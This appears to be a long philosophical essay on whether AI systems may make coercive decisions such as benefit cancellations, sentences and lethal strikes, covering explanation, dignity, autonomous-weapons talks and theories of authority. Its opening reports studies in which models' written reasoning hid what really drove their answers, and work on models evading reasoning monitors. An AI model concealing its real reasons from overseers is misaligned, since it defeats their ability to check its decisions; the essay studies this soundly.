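In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a clue to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favoured it. When the clue changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the clue. It did in about 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. In the other cases, the reasoning gave other grounds for the answer.

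*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. The answer was correct and the method it described was valid, but the model had not used that method.

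Both studies used models that newer ones have replaced, and neither involved legal decisions. The problem may also be smaller for harder tasks. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models had much more trouble concealing their reasons when they could not solve a problem without writing out the steps (*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, 2025). Calculating someone's entitlement over several years might require such steps. Judging whether their excuse is believable probably does not, because a model can reach that judgment in one step and justify it afterwards.

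An agency should therefore not treat a well-written explanation as evidence of how its system decided. A claimant who reads in her letter that she lost her payment because she gave no medical certificate will go and get one, but if the real cause was something else in her file, the certificate may make no difference.

### Human judges rationalise too

Volokh replies that human judges are no better. He argues that people often cannot tell why they believed one witness over another, so they react first and then look for a persuasive explanation. He cites evidence that judges' feelings about litigants influence their rulings in ways the law does not allow. In his lecture, Sunstein adds that judges are more likely to release defendants who look well-groomed in their police photographs, or who have wide or puffy faces. Presumably few judges mention these features when explaining their decisions.

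Human decisions may also be simpler than they look. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites British research from 2001 in which a short list of cues, applied in a fixed order, reproduced bail decisions well. The judges in the Utah trial decided on a computer and did not hear from the defendant. They used the charges, a paragraph or two by the arresting officer, and whatever criminal record they chose to look up. Tasioulas is writing about appeal judges, who hear arguments and publish reasons, so his objection has much less force when the human alternative is a judge who does neither.

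He answers that we understand other people's reasoning partly because we share their nature, which helps us interpret even a judge who doesn't fully understand himself. He adds that a human judge is at least capable of living up to the ideal, which gives litigants something to hope for. This hope is worth most where litigants can act on it, for example through an appeal in which another judge tests the stated reasons. Without such a procedure, a defendant gains little from the fact that the judge who jailed him could have been more thoughtful.

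Software also has an advantage that Tasioulas does not consider. Volokh suggests giving an AI judge the same case repeatedly, changing only a witness's race or sex, and making it forget each version before it sees the next. If the outcome changes, that detail affected it, regardless of the reasons given in the written opinion. Nobody can reliably do this to a human judge, who would remember the case. It may therefore be easier to investigate what causes a program's decisions than what causes ours, but only if the agency runs such tests and lets outsiders see the results.

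### Answering for the decision

Even if a system's stated legal reasons always caused its decisions, Tasioulas thinks it would lack the commitments a human judge makes. An old-fashioned program that followed written rules might come close to meeting that condition. A judge commits herself to following the law, to making her decisions match it, and to a particular ruling as what the law requires. These commitments let her answer for the ruling, which a system cannot do if it is unable to step back and consider whether to commit itself to anything.

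Tasioulas agrees that the people who design an automated system and put it into use can answer for it, but says that this is a different kind of answerability from a judge's. They answer to everyone for a system whose individual decisions they often did not expect, while a judge answers to one person for what she decided about him. In Mr Pintarich's case, the tax office could answer for its bulk letters in general, but the official who sent his letter could not explain the sentence in it that mattered.

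Tasioulas also values what he calls reciprocity. Citizens use their reason to work out what the law requires of them, and officials use theirs to apply the same law. Both happen in a trial, where the parties argue that they kept to the law and the judge shows that she considered their arguments. A language model can reply relevantly to a claimant's arguments, but on Tasioulas's view it has no commitment to the law that the claimant could share.

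Both points concern what a system can do, not whether it can suffer. If Semler is right that a robot without feelings could respond to moral reasons, a future system might be able to make the kind of commitments Tasioulas describes.

He accepts that better results and lower costs could outweigh the loss and justify using AI judges, and he expects the answer to vary with the area of law, the values at stake and the available resources. He notes that courts have a backlog of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Someone who has waited years for a ruling on a small debt might reasonably prefer a quick decision from software, especially if she could appeal to a person. She would have much less reason to accept a software decision that could send her to prison.

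### Acting for the right reasons

Tasioulas's argument applies less well to weapons, because nobody expects a soldier to explain an attack to the enemy before carrying it out. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make an argument that does apply, in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argue that moral judgment cannot be reduced to a list of rules, because any list will give the wrong answer in some unforeseen case. They conclude that a machine that can only follow rules cannot exercise moral judgment.

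This objection, like Véliz's similar point about unforeseen cases, counts more against a weapon with a written target profile than against systems that learn from examples, as people do. Nobody has written down all the rules of English usage, yet language models have learned to write English. Anyone making the objection would need to show that moral judgment differs from other skills that people cannot fully put into rules.

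In their other argument, they grant that a machine might always make the right choice. They imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. His country is fighting a just war, and he kills only legitimate targets. Most of us would still think there was something wrong with sending him, and they say this is because he does not act for the right reasons. On their view, a machine does not act for the right reasons either, because it does not act for reasons at all.

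The comparison is not entirely fair to the machine. The racist soldier troubles us partly because of his hatred, which the machine does not have. He also troubles us because he would probably kill innocent people if he thought he could get away with it, and careful testing might rule this out for a machine. A closer comparison is a soldier who feels no hatred and would never break the rules, but does not care whether his targets deserve to die. It seems worse to be killed by him than by someone who regrets having to do it, but many people would accept him if he killed fewer civilians by mistake.

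A commander may have the right reasons for a strike even if the weapon has none. If he chose the target because it was about to attack a village, the strike happens for that reason. If he only activated the weapon over an area, he had a reason to permit attacks there, but nobody had a reason to kill the specific person it killed.

### Discretion and mercy

Officials should sometimes soften the law, through equity or mercy. *Equity* means departing from a rule because it would produce an injustice that its makers did not foresee. *Mercy* means punishing someone less than the law allows, out of compassion. Lord Sales, a British judge whom Tasioulas quotes, reports a fear that AI would be incapable of either.

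Kant thought that courts should not consider equity, and that showing mercy to offenders was generally a grave injustice. Sunstein and his co-authors treat discretion as a likely source of noise. Tasioulas replies that departing from a rule is noisy only if there is no good reason to do so, or if officials do not reliably recognise the reasons. He adds that mercy can be part of the law, as when sentencing guidelines tell judges to be lenient to offenders who repent.

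Judges' use of discretion supports both sides. When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges gave young defendants lighter sentences than their high scores suggested, according to research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac described in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). The judges also used the scores less over time. Youth makes people more likely to reoffend, but many people also think it makes them less to blame, which a score that measures only risk cannot reflect. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), following the scores strictly would have meant relatively longer sentences for the young. But discretion also allows judges to be influenced by irrelevant details, such as a defendant's haircut.

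Volokh thinks we should want merciful judgments, whether or not they come from merciful judges. This is convincing for equity. If a rule would cut off a woman who missed an appointment because she was giving birth, she needs the agency to make an exception, and it hardly matters whether a person or a machine identifies that the exception is justified. A language model may well identify such cases better than a hurried official.

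Mercy is harder to separate from the person who shows it. Suppose a judge could lawfully send a man to prison for four years but gives him two because his remorse moves her. A program trained on thousands of such cases might impose the same sentence, but nobody would have been moved by his remorse or forgiven him part of his punishment. Legislators can supply some of the missing compassion themselves by writing leniency into the rules, but they cannot do so for circumstances they have not imagined, and those are often the ones in which people ask for mercy.

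## Dignity: being sentenced or killed by something that cannot recognise a person

Mercy seems to depend on who decides as well as on what they decide. Some critics think this is true of every severe coercive decision. They would object to a program that sent people to prison even if all its sentences were correct and all its stated reasons genuine, because they think it would violate the dignity of the people it sentenced. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

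1. A severe coercive decision is permissible only if someone recognises the person it affects as a person, and bears the weight of deciding.
2. A machine can do neither of these things.
3. If a machine decides alone, nobody else does them either.
4. So the decision wrongs the person it affects, even if it is correct.

The argument covers only severe decisions. Hardly anyone would say that an automatic parking fine violates a driver's dignity.

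### Two kinds of respect

Stephen Darwall introduced the idea of recognition respect in a 1977 article, where he distinguished it from appraisal respect. Appraisal respect is a high opinion of someone's character or achievements, so some people deserve more of it than others. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when we decide how to act, and everyone has an equal claim to it. A judge may despise a murderer and still show him recognition respect by listening to his defence and refusing to lengthen his sentence just to frighten other people.

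On this definition, a machine might be able to show recognition respect. If Semler is right that a robot without feelings could respond to moral reasons, the robot could presumably give weight to the fact that someone is a person. Critics therefore need a richer idea of recognition, such as the one Susienka (2026) offers in *Bearing the Moral Weight*.

Susienka thinks that people facing a life-changing decision deserve to have someone see them as equals and understand how vulnerable they are. This person must appreciate what the decision will mean for the particular life it affects, endorse the decision as their own and communicate it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view, AI cannot do this because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability. A judge who only reads out a sentence chosen by a program does not bear the moral weight either,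 because she did not make the decision.

### Prison sentences and refused treatment

Susienka's examples are a sentence of life in prison and a refusal to cover life-saving treatment. She focuses on people who already have duties to the person affected, as judges have to defendants and doctors to patients. Her objection, which applies to correct decisions as well as mistaken ones, is that someone whose job was to take responsibility for the decision has stopped doing so.

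Suppose an insurer's program correctly refuses to pay for a treatment because it would not work. Susienka thinks the patient still deserves a decision from someone who understands what the refusal means for her and is prepared to take responsibility for it. Most of us would want that too, but a claims handler who refuses fifty requests a day can't give much thought to each, and an insurer that hired enough staff to consider each one carefully would have less money for treatment. Susienka accepts that a society might reasonably choose AI for some decisions, and she wants public deliberation to settle which ones people should have a right to have made by a human.

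Susienka also argues that handing over such decisions damages the people who used to make them. A judge who repeatedly has to impose a harsh sentence in person has reason to keep asking whether the law is just. She draws on John Dewey, who thought democracy depends on citizens feeling "effective responsibility" for their society. This part of her argument should appeal even to someone who judges courts only by their results, because a legislature that automated sentencing would lose some of the people most likely to tell it that a law was cruel.

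Her complaint about statistics is less convincing. She says we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, and that a prediction based on other people treats the defendant as a "kind". But a judge who refuses bail because the defendant has bought a ticket abroad is also generalising from other people. The judge's advantage is that she can ask him about the ticket and change her mind if he says his mother is dying.

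Susienka allows that someone whom human judges have repeatedly treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge, and she does not insist on preventing this. If a defendant may decline recognition respect, her argument supports a right to a human judge rather than a ban on automated ones. A soldier facing an autonomous weapon, however, cannot choose to have a human decide instead.

### A judge who could be the defendant

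In 2019, the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson gave a different reason for wanting human judges, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. Judgment is role-reversible if the person judging could be in the position of the person judged. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could stand trial for theft herself next year. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think role-reversibility is part of what makes judgment democratic, and that AI judgment would lack it even if AI systems decided cases better than people do.

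The requirement that decision-makers be subject to the rules they apply is different from a requirement that they be sentient. A program that could suffer but could not be prosecuted or imprisoned would fail it, because it would be judging people under laws that did not apply to it. A benefits official who feels no sympathy for claimants would meet it, because he could lose his job and have to claim benefits himself.

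Human judges do not always meet the role-reversal requirement. An immigration judge who was born a citizen has little reason to fear deportation, and a judge in a youth court will never be a child again. A defender of the requirement could reply that the immigration judge might have been born in another country, whereas a program could not have been born anywhere. This reply preserves the distinction between people and programs, but the judge then qualifies because she shares the defendant's human condition, not because she risks being in his place. Role-reversal then adds little to Susienka's point about shared vulnerability.

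### From the courtroom to the battlefield

Susienka leaves autonomous weapons aside, because decisions in combat are often rushed and soldiers do not relate to their enemies as judges do to defendants. Other writers have made dignity central to the case against such weapons. Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that killing is arbitrary unless a human has considered whether lethal force is justified in the particular situation. He compared this to due process in a criminal court. On his view, a state may not delegate the decision to kill to an automated process, however accurate, just as it may not delegate a death sentence to one.

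In 2013, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called on states to suspend the development and use of lethal autonomous robots. He thought a human being should make each decision to use lethal force and come to terms with each life lost. He later added that a person facing such a machine has no hope of appealing to anyone's humanity.

Such an appeal can work without words. In an essay on the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell recalled having the chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire, partly because a man in that state looked to him like a fellow creature rather than a Fascist.

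The laws of war would probably have allowed the shot, so the story is a good example of recognition but weak evidence that machines wrong the people they kill. If the soldier had no right to be spared, an autonomous weapon that shot him would have deprived him of a chance of mercy without violating his rights. Heyns could answer that war is worse for everyone who fights in it if nobody ever has that chance. This is plausible, but it is an argument about the kind of war we should want and doesn't show that each target can demand the chance.

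### Mines, shells and contempt

Weapons that cannot recognise a person are much older than artificial intelligence. An anti-personnel mine explodes under whoever steps on it, whether child or soldier. Many states have renounced such mines, mostly because they are indiscriminate and remain dangerous long after a war ends. Someone who accepts the dignity argument can consistently add that mines violate dignity too. But then the violation has little to do with software, and a ban limited to AI weapons would leave out one of the clearest examples.

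Artillery is a harder case for the argument, because few people think that lawfully shelling a trench violates the dignity of the soldiers in it. The gun crew fires at coordinates and may know only that the people there are enemy troops. A defender of the argument could reply that a human being still chose that trench, at that moment, for a reason. This is a good reply, but it also permits some autonomous weapons. A commander who sends one against a particular group of enemy vehicles for the next ten minutes has thought about the target at least as carefully as the artillery officer. The argument would then apply only to weapons that search so widely, or for so long, that nobody has considered whom they are likely to kill.

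A soldier who kills a lawful target with contempt raises a different problem. If a killer must actually recognise the target as a person, this soldier's shot is impermissible, even though another soldier could rightly have fired it. If the killer need only be *capable* of recognition, the shot is permissible, but the soldier showed the dead man no more respect than a machine would have.

We can condemn the soldier for his contempt, but not a machine for lacking a respect it was never capable of. This difference is real, but it concerns whom we can blame afterwards, so it is closer to Sparrow's argument about responsibility than to a claim about recognition.

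The argument is more defensible if its demand applies to whoever orders the attack. Before using lethal force, that person would have to know enough about the people who might be killed to have a reason for attacking them in particular. This would rule out many uses of autonomous weapons, and also some bombardments that soldiers carry out without any automation.

### Who commits the wrong?

It also matters who is supposed to have wronged the target. Jeff McMahan observed that neither a falling boulder nor a charging tiger can violate anyone's rights, because neither is subject to moral constraints. The same seems true of a weapon that isn't a moral agent. Judith Thomson defended the less popular view that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. On that view, the weapon itself could wrong its victims.

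A simpler explanation is that the disrespect comes from the people who use the system. A judge who sentences people by tossing a coin disrespects them, even though the coin does not. Likewise, the commander who launches a weapon and the state that supplied it owe respect to the people it may kill, and they still owe it when they hand the task to something that has no duties.

This also avoids an absurd result. If some killings were wrong because of the killer's attitude, such as his willingness to use people as mere means, then an army could turn a wrongful killing into an innocent one by automating it, because a machine has no attitudes.

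The moral rules for soldiers may not carry over to weapons. A frightened soldier who has one second to react and shoots a civilian he mistakes for an attacker may have an excuse. Most people also think he may give some extra weight to his own survival. A weapon feels no fear and has no life to protect, so its owners can't claim that excuse or permission on its behalf. This is a reason to hold weapons to a stricter standard than soldiers, for example by requiring them not to fire in cases of doubt, even if the enemy may destroy them.

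Rules that depend on intentions are harder to apply to autonomous weapons. Many philosophers distinguish a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, foreseeing that some civilians nearby will die, from one who kills the same number of civilians to terrorise the rest. If an autonomous weapon destroys a factory and kills the people next door, investigators may be unable to tell whether it was attacking the factory or the people. They can find out what its commanders intended, but the weapon may have pursued a different goal. One solution is to base the weapon's rules on civilians' rights, for instance by prohibiting any attack directed at civilians, whatever its purpose.

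### Is dignity the right objection?

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubted in 2016 that autonomous weapons pose a special threat to human dignity. He thought people invoke dignity too freely, and that it makes little difference to the victims of an attack whether a pilot was on board. A village that lives in terror of bombing suffers the same fear and deaths either way.

A person can be wronged without noticing it, for example when a friend secretly reads their diary. Birnbacher's opponents could therefore say that the victim of an autonomous weapon suffers an indignity without knowing it. But a diary's owner has an obvious interest in privacy. Opponents of autonomous weapons need to identify a similar interest that someone killed instantly had in the mental life of his killer.

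A German case also shows that humans can knowingly violate dignity. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that this would treat the innocent passengers as mere objects. The defence minister would have had to give the order and might have agonised over it, but the court did not think this was enough to make the order acceptable.

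The roboticist Amanda Sharkey reviewed the arguments in 2019 and advised opponents of autonomous weapons against relying on dignity alone. She noted that the word has several meanings and that opponents have other strong objections, such as doubts about whether the weapons can distinguish civilians from combatants. Susienka, however, considers the idea's breadth useful at this stage because it draws attention to several related concerns. That breadth may help in public debate, but a commander needs to know which attacks a rule forbids.

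### If machines killed fewer civilians

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the late 2000s that autonomous weapons might eventually behave better than soldiers, because they do not need to shoot first to protect themselves and do not panic or act out of revenge. He cited an official survey of American troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, and fewer than half agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He used the survey to argue that critics should compare autonomous weapons with real soldiers, not ideal ones.

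If he is right, acting on the dignity argument could mean more civilian deaths. Suppose that for every 100 strikes, soldiers kill 10 civilians and autonomous weapons kill 6. A civilian who did not know whether she would be among the dead would have good reason to prefer the autonomous weapons, even if she would rather a human made the decision. It would be strange to expose her to a greater risk of death for the sake of her own dignity.

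However, an army may carry out more strikes if autonomous weapons are cheap and put no soldiers at risk. In this example, 200 autonomous strikes would kill 12 civilians, more than the soldiers did. The advantage disappears once the army carries out more than about 167 strikes for every 100 it would have carried out with soldiers.

Arkin's comparison is also most favourable to robots when the alternative is infantry under fire. A remote drone pilot has no reason to fear for her life either, and software could help her identify civilians while leaving the decision to her. Proponents would need to show that autonomous weapons do better than people with this kind of help. They would also have to count cases like Orwell's, since removing fear and anger removes compassion as well. No one has good records of how often soldiers hold back when they could lawfully shoot.

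Arkin's argument is about what future robots might achieve, so it cannot justify deploying a weapon that nobody has shown to be more careful than soldiers. It also has little bearing on enemy combatants, who would be targets of both soldiers and robots. Statistics about civilians therefore cannot settle whether the dignity argument holds for combatants.

### What the negotiators have agreed

States have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty adopted in 1980. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The laser protocol helps those who oppose autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity, because it shows that states will sometimes ban one way of harming soldiers even when it remains lawful to kill them with other weapons.

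Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed a text defining these weapons in early September 2026. A group of governmental experts produced the text, reaching consensus on the elements of a possible instrument but leaving open whether it should be binding. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

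Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots called for the convention's November review conference to begin negotiations at once, under a one-year mandate, on a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

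The conference operated by consensus, so a few states could block a proposal that most others supported. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. It also reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, and that the final talks ran past four in the morning. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

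The experts will now work on an instrument during 2027 and 2028. They are due to recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. A News describes the disagreement as one about whether new obligations are needed or existing humanitarian law is adequate. Stop Killer Robots says more than 95 countries expressed support for a treaty during the conference. It has suggested the General Assembly as an alternative forum because no single state could block negotiations there.

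The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. A News reports that the committee wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

The proposed ban on targeting people is closest to the dignity argument, since it would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong person. It would clearly cover the Turkish Kargu-2 drone if, as reported, the drone attacked retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to its operator, although its manufacturer disputes that it acted autonomously. The ban might allow the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that seeks out and destroys radar emitters, even though a radar station may have a crew inside. It would make little difference to the crew that the weapon was aimed at the radar. Just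 Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) discusses both drones.

### The American directive

The United States does not accept that a person must approve each target of every autonomous weapon. The Defense Department issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to a June 2026 copy of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. As Just Security explains, the directive distinguishes autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, from semi-autonomous ones, which can attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

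Under the US Defense Department's directive, all weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. Just Security reads the directive as not currently authorising the department to deploy any fully autonomous offensive weapon, but notes that the department has never directly said it isn't deploying them.

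An example from Just Security shows how much can depend on the idea of a target group. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one. The commander had a reason to attack that formation, but he has not considered whether the tank now behind a farmhouse belongs to it, or who is in the farmhouse.

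In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to review and update the directive. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum is meant to speed up AI adoption while preserving "clear lines of accountability". In a letter about the directive, Senator Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host American forces.

The armed forces had already revised their separate doctrine on choosing targets in April. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new version foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and says that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns that relying exclusively on AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions,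 and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

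## Whether authority over people can be handed to software

The Pentagon's directive assumes that commanders may order attacks, and regulates how far a weapon may replace their judgment. Tax offices and benefits agencies claim the further power to tell people what they must do and to be obeyed. Whether software could have this power depends on what entitles anyone to it. Some philosophers think authority depends on how well it serves the people subject to it, and a good enough machine might serve them very well. Others think it also matters who holds power and how they use it.

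### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known theory of the first kind, the *service conception* of authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out its three theses. Here A is the authority and B is the person subject to it:

1. Normal justification: the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following A's directives than by acting on those reasons directly.
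2. Dependence: A should base the directives on those same reasons.
3. Pre-emption: A's directives replace B's own reasons for and against the act, and are not just one more consideration for her to weigh.

Taxes are a simple example. Citizens already have reason to pay a fair share towards common needs, but they can't each work out their share alone. A tax law sets the amount, and they are supposed to pay it without weighing it against their own views of what would be fair. Raz thought the ability to secure this kind of coordination was a major factor in making political authority legitimate.

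Raz's test does not explicitly require an authority to have a mind. On some English motorways, software lowers the speed limit on the overhead signs when sensors detect slowing traffic. Drivers already have reason not to hit the queue ahead, but they cannot see it, so they avoid it more reliably by obeying the sign than by using their own judgment. The software seems to pass Raz's test as well as a traffic officer would. If another program were equally good at working out what people owe in tax, the theory would seem to allow it authority over taxpayers.

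### Conditions a machine might fail

Raz's test applies to each person and each directive separately, so a program that is usually right can still lack authority in a particular case. A program might calculate 99% of debts correctly but issue an order for a claimant to repay $2,000 that she does not owe. If she has payslips that the program lacks, she is better placed to judge this debt, and the program has no authority over her in this case. Nor does a human official who ignores her payslips. Raz doubted that states have all the authority they claim.

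The dependence thesis is a greater obstacle for programs that learn from correlations. A tax program that adds up someone's income bases her bill on the reasons she has to pay, but a program that estimates her debt from her postcode does not, even if its estimates are usually close.

Opacity makes pre-emption harder to defend. Critics say it is irrational to follow a directive without looking at the facts of the case. Raz answered that people should override a directive only when it is clearly mistaken, and need not deliberate otherwise. But this requires them to be able to recognise a clear mistake. A taxpayer billed for a house she has never owned can see the mistake if the bill lists the house, but has nothing to check if it states only a total.

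Raz also accepted that deciding for oneself is sometimes more important than deciding well. Government psychologists might choose a man's friends better than he would, but they would have no authority to do so. This *independence* condition would deny a machine the authority to run people's private lives. It offers little protection against automated penalties, because people accused of breaking the law are not entitled to judge their own cases.

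These conditions limit a machine's authority but do not rule it out. Stephen Darwall thinks Raz's theory is incomplete, and gives the example of a financial adviser whose clients do best when they follow her instructions. She still has no standing to demand that they obey, and they do not have to answer to her if they don't. Raz replied that a power to impose duties is different from a right to rule, and that he was explaining only the power. This is a large concession for coercive decisions, because even if claimants ought to do what a program tells them, it does not follow that the program, or anyone else, may punish them for refusing.

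Other philosophers add conditions that Raz did not. Nathan Adams holds that an authority must be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with changing other people's duties. David Enoch holds that exercising authority involves intending to give someone a reason to act and intending her to recognise that intention. Software without intentions cannot do this, but the highways agency can, since it put up the signs so that drivers would obey them. On Enoch's view, the agency can therefore exercise its own authority through the motorway software. We would still need to know how the agency came to have any authority.

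### Who holds power, and how they use it

Even if you would make better financial decisions for a friend who spends impulsively than she makes herself, you are not entitled to make them. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, use this example to argue that a system is not legitimate just because it is accurate, fair and efficient. Those qualities concern how well someone uses power, not why that person should have it. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, describe the underlying disagreement as one between theories that base legitimacy on the will of citizens and theories, such as Raz's, that base it on whether decisions meet a standard of correctness. They favour combining the two.

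In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) separates three questions about power: what it is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. He thinks power over others is always open to objection, at least at first sight, because it conflicts with individual liberty, equality between citizens and collective self-government. A good enough purpose can outweigh this objection, but to remove it, the powerful must also follow proper procedures and have proper authority. Proper procedures include limits on what officials may do, clear rules that people know in advance, a chance to see the evidence and reply, and a way to challenge decisions and replace the people who make them. For those who govern, proper authority comes from democratic authorisation.

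Lazar derives a *publicity requirement* from this. Any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether the people who govern her are doing so legitimately and with proper authority. Citizens who authorise power they cannot inspect are like patients who consent to an operation without knowing what it is. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. He was chosen, but neither of you can prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable any authority.

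Tasioulas wants judges to explain themselves to the litigant, but Lazar thinks the state owes explanations mainly to the political community, and that these can often cover a whole system rather than each decision. He says that someone who receives a justified penalty from an illegitimate system will often have no valid complaint of her own, although her fellow citizens will. This is plausible for a parking fine but much less so for a prison sentence imposed by a secret program, since the prisoner surely has a stronger claim than his neighbours to know how it happened.

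In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar says that we should not simply eliminate government by algorithm, because people can exercise this kind of power properly. Stone and Mittelstadt add that automation does not always need fresh authorisation. For example, an insurer with a legal right to set premiums may use software to set them. New authorisation is needed when automation gives power to someone new or substantially changes the power someone already had.

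Stone and Mittelstadt use the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Lazar points out that the head of the company that makes it can influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once, which was previously possible only through legislatures and courts. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that consent cannot legitimise this power, because a defendant has no other court to go to. They prefer democratic authorisation, in which legislatures and regulators set the limits and leave technical choices to experts. They accept that in practice this makes the power only partly legitimate, because wealth gives some citizens more influence than others.

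Their division of labour works only if legislators can tell which choices are technical. How many harmless people a court may jail to prevent one crime is plainly not a technical choice, but in the software it may appear as a single number that an engineer has to fill in.

### Why few people object to speed cameras

A speed camera measures a car's speed, photographs its number plate and sets off a process that ends in a fine. Where the process is fully automatic, software fines people without anyone considering their cases, yet few people object in principle.

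Raz's theory suggests one explanation. The legislature has already told drivers what to do by setting the speed limit, so the camera is not directing them. Lazar's questions also have easy answers: the purpose is road safety, the rule is public, and elected representatives approved it. The camera also passes a test proposed by Philip Pettit and described by Rubel and colleagues, under which power is legitimate if people whose wishes it frustrates can regard the result as just tough luck. A driver caught doing 70 in a 50 zone can regard her fine this way, but she could not if the mayor had aimed the camera at her because he disliked her.

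It is less clear which feature of the camera matters most. Low stakes are important, since most of us would want a judge to hear the case if the penalty were a month in prison. But low stakes are not enough. A camera might impose a $50 fine for "dangerous driving", detected from unpublished patterns. The fine would be small, but drivers wouldn't know how to avoid it. A right of appeal would not help much, because they wouldn't know what to argue. Appeals are more useful against an ordinary camera that has misread a number plate, since the owner can show that her car was somewhere else.

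The absence of discretion is harder to assess. A police officer might let off a man who was speeding to get his wife to hospital. A speed camera would fine him, but he could write to the police and ask them to cancel the fine. We can accept a camera that has no discretion partly because the police still have some. A car that could not exceed the limit would restrict him more seriously, because he could not break the rule and explain himself later. Lazar discusses this kind of control, which Roger Brownsword calls "technological management".

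For small penalties, automated enforcement seems acceptable mainly because the rule is fixed and public, so the legislature has decided what to punish and the camera only identifies who has done it. If the police let the manufacturer choose how far above the limit a driver must go to trigger the camera, the manufacturer would be deciding part of what to punish.

Even with a fixed rule, automation can increase the state's power. Suppose police officers catch one speeding driver in 500 and fine her $100. The expected cost of speeding is then:

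$100 × 1/500 = $0.20

If cameras catch every speeding driver, the expected cost of a $100 fine is the full $100, although the law is the same. Lazar notes that making a penalty more certain adds to its force, just as making it more severe does. Legislators who set the fine when most drivers escaped it may never have considered whether it was fair to fine every speeding driver. On Stone and Mittelstadt's view, this change in enforcement could be large enough to need new authorisation.

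### Germany's section 35a

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and there is neither *discretion* nor a *margin of assessment*. Officials have discretion when the law lets them choose between outcomes, and a margin of assessment when it leaves them some latitude in applying a vague term, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post. European data protection law separately limits automated decisions.

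The section does not apply to speeding fines. The Act excludes regulatory offences, and German law gives the authorities discretion over whether to pursue them. Welfare benefits come under a separate provision of the Social Code, which allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The agency must also consider relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automated process would miss.

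Under a rule like section 35a, fully automating the Australian payment cancellations would have become unlawful as soon as Parliament gave officials discretion over them. The rule alone would not have stopped the program, because someone would still have had to notice that the law had changed.

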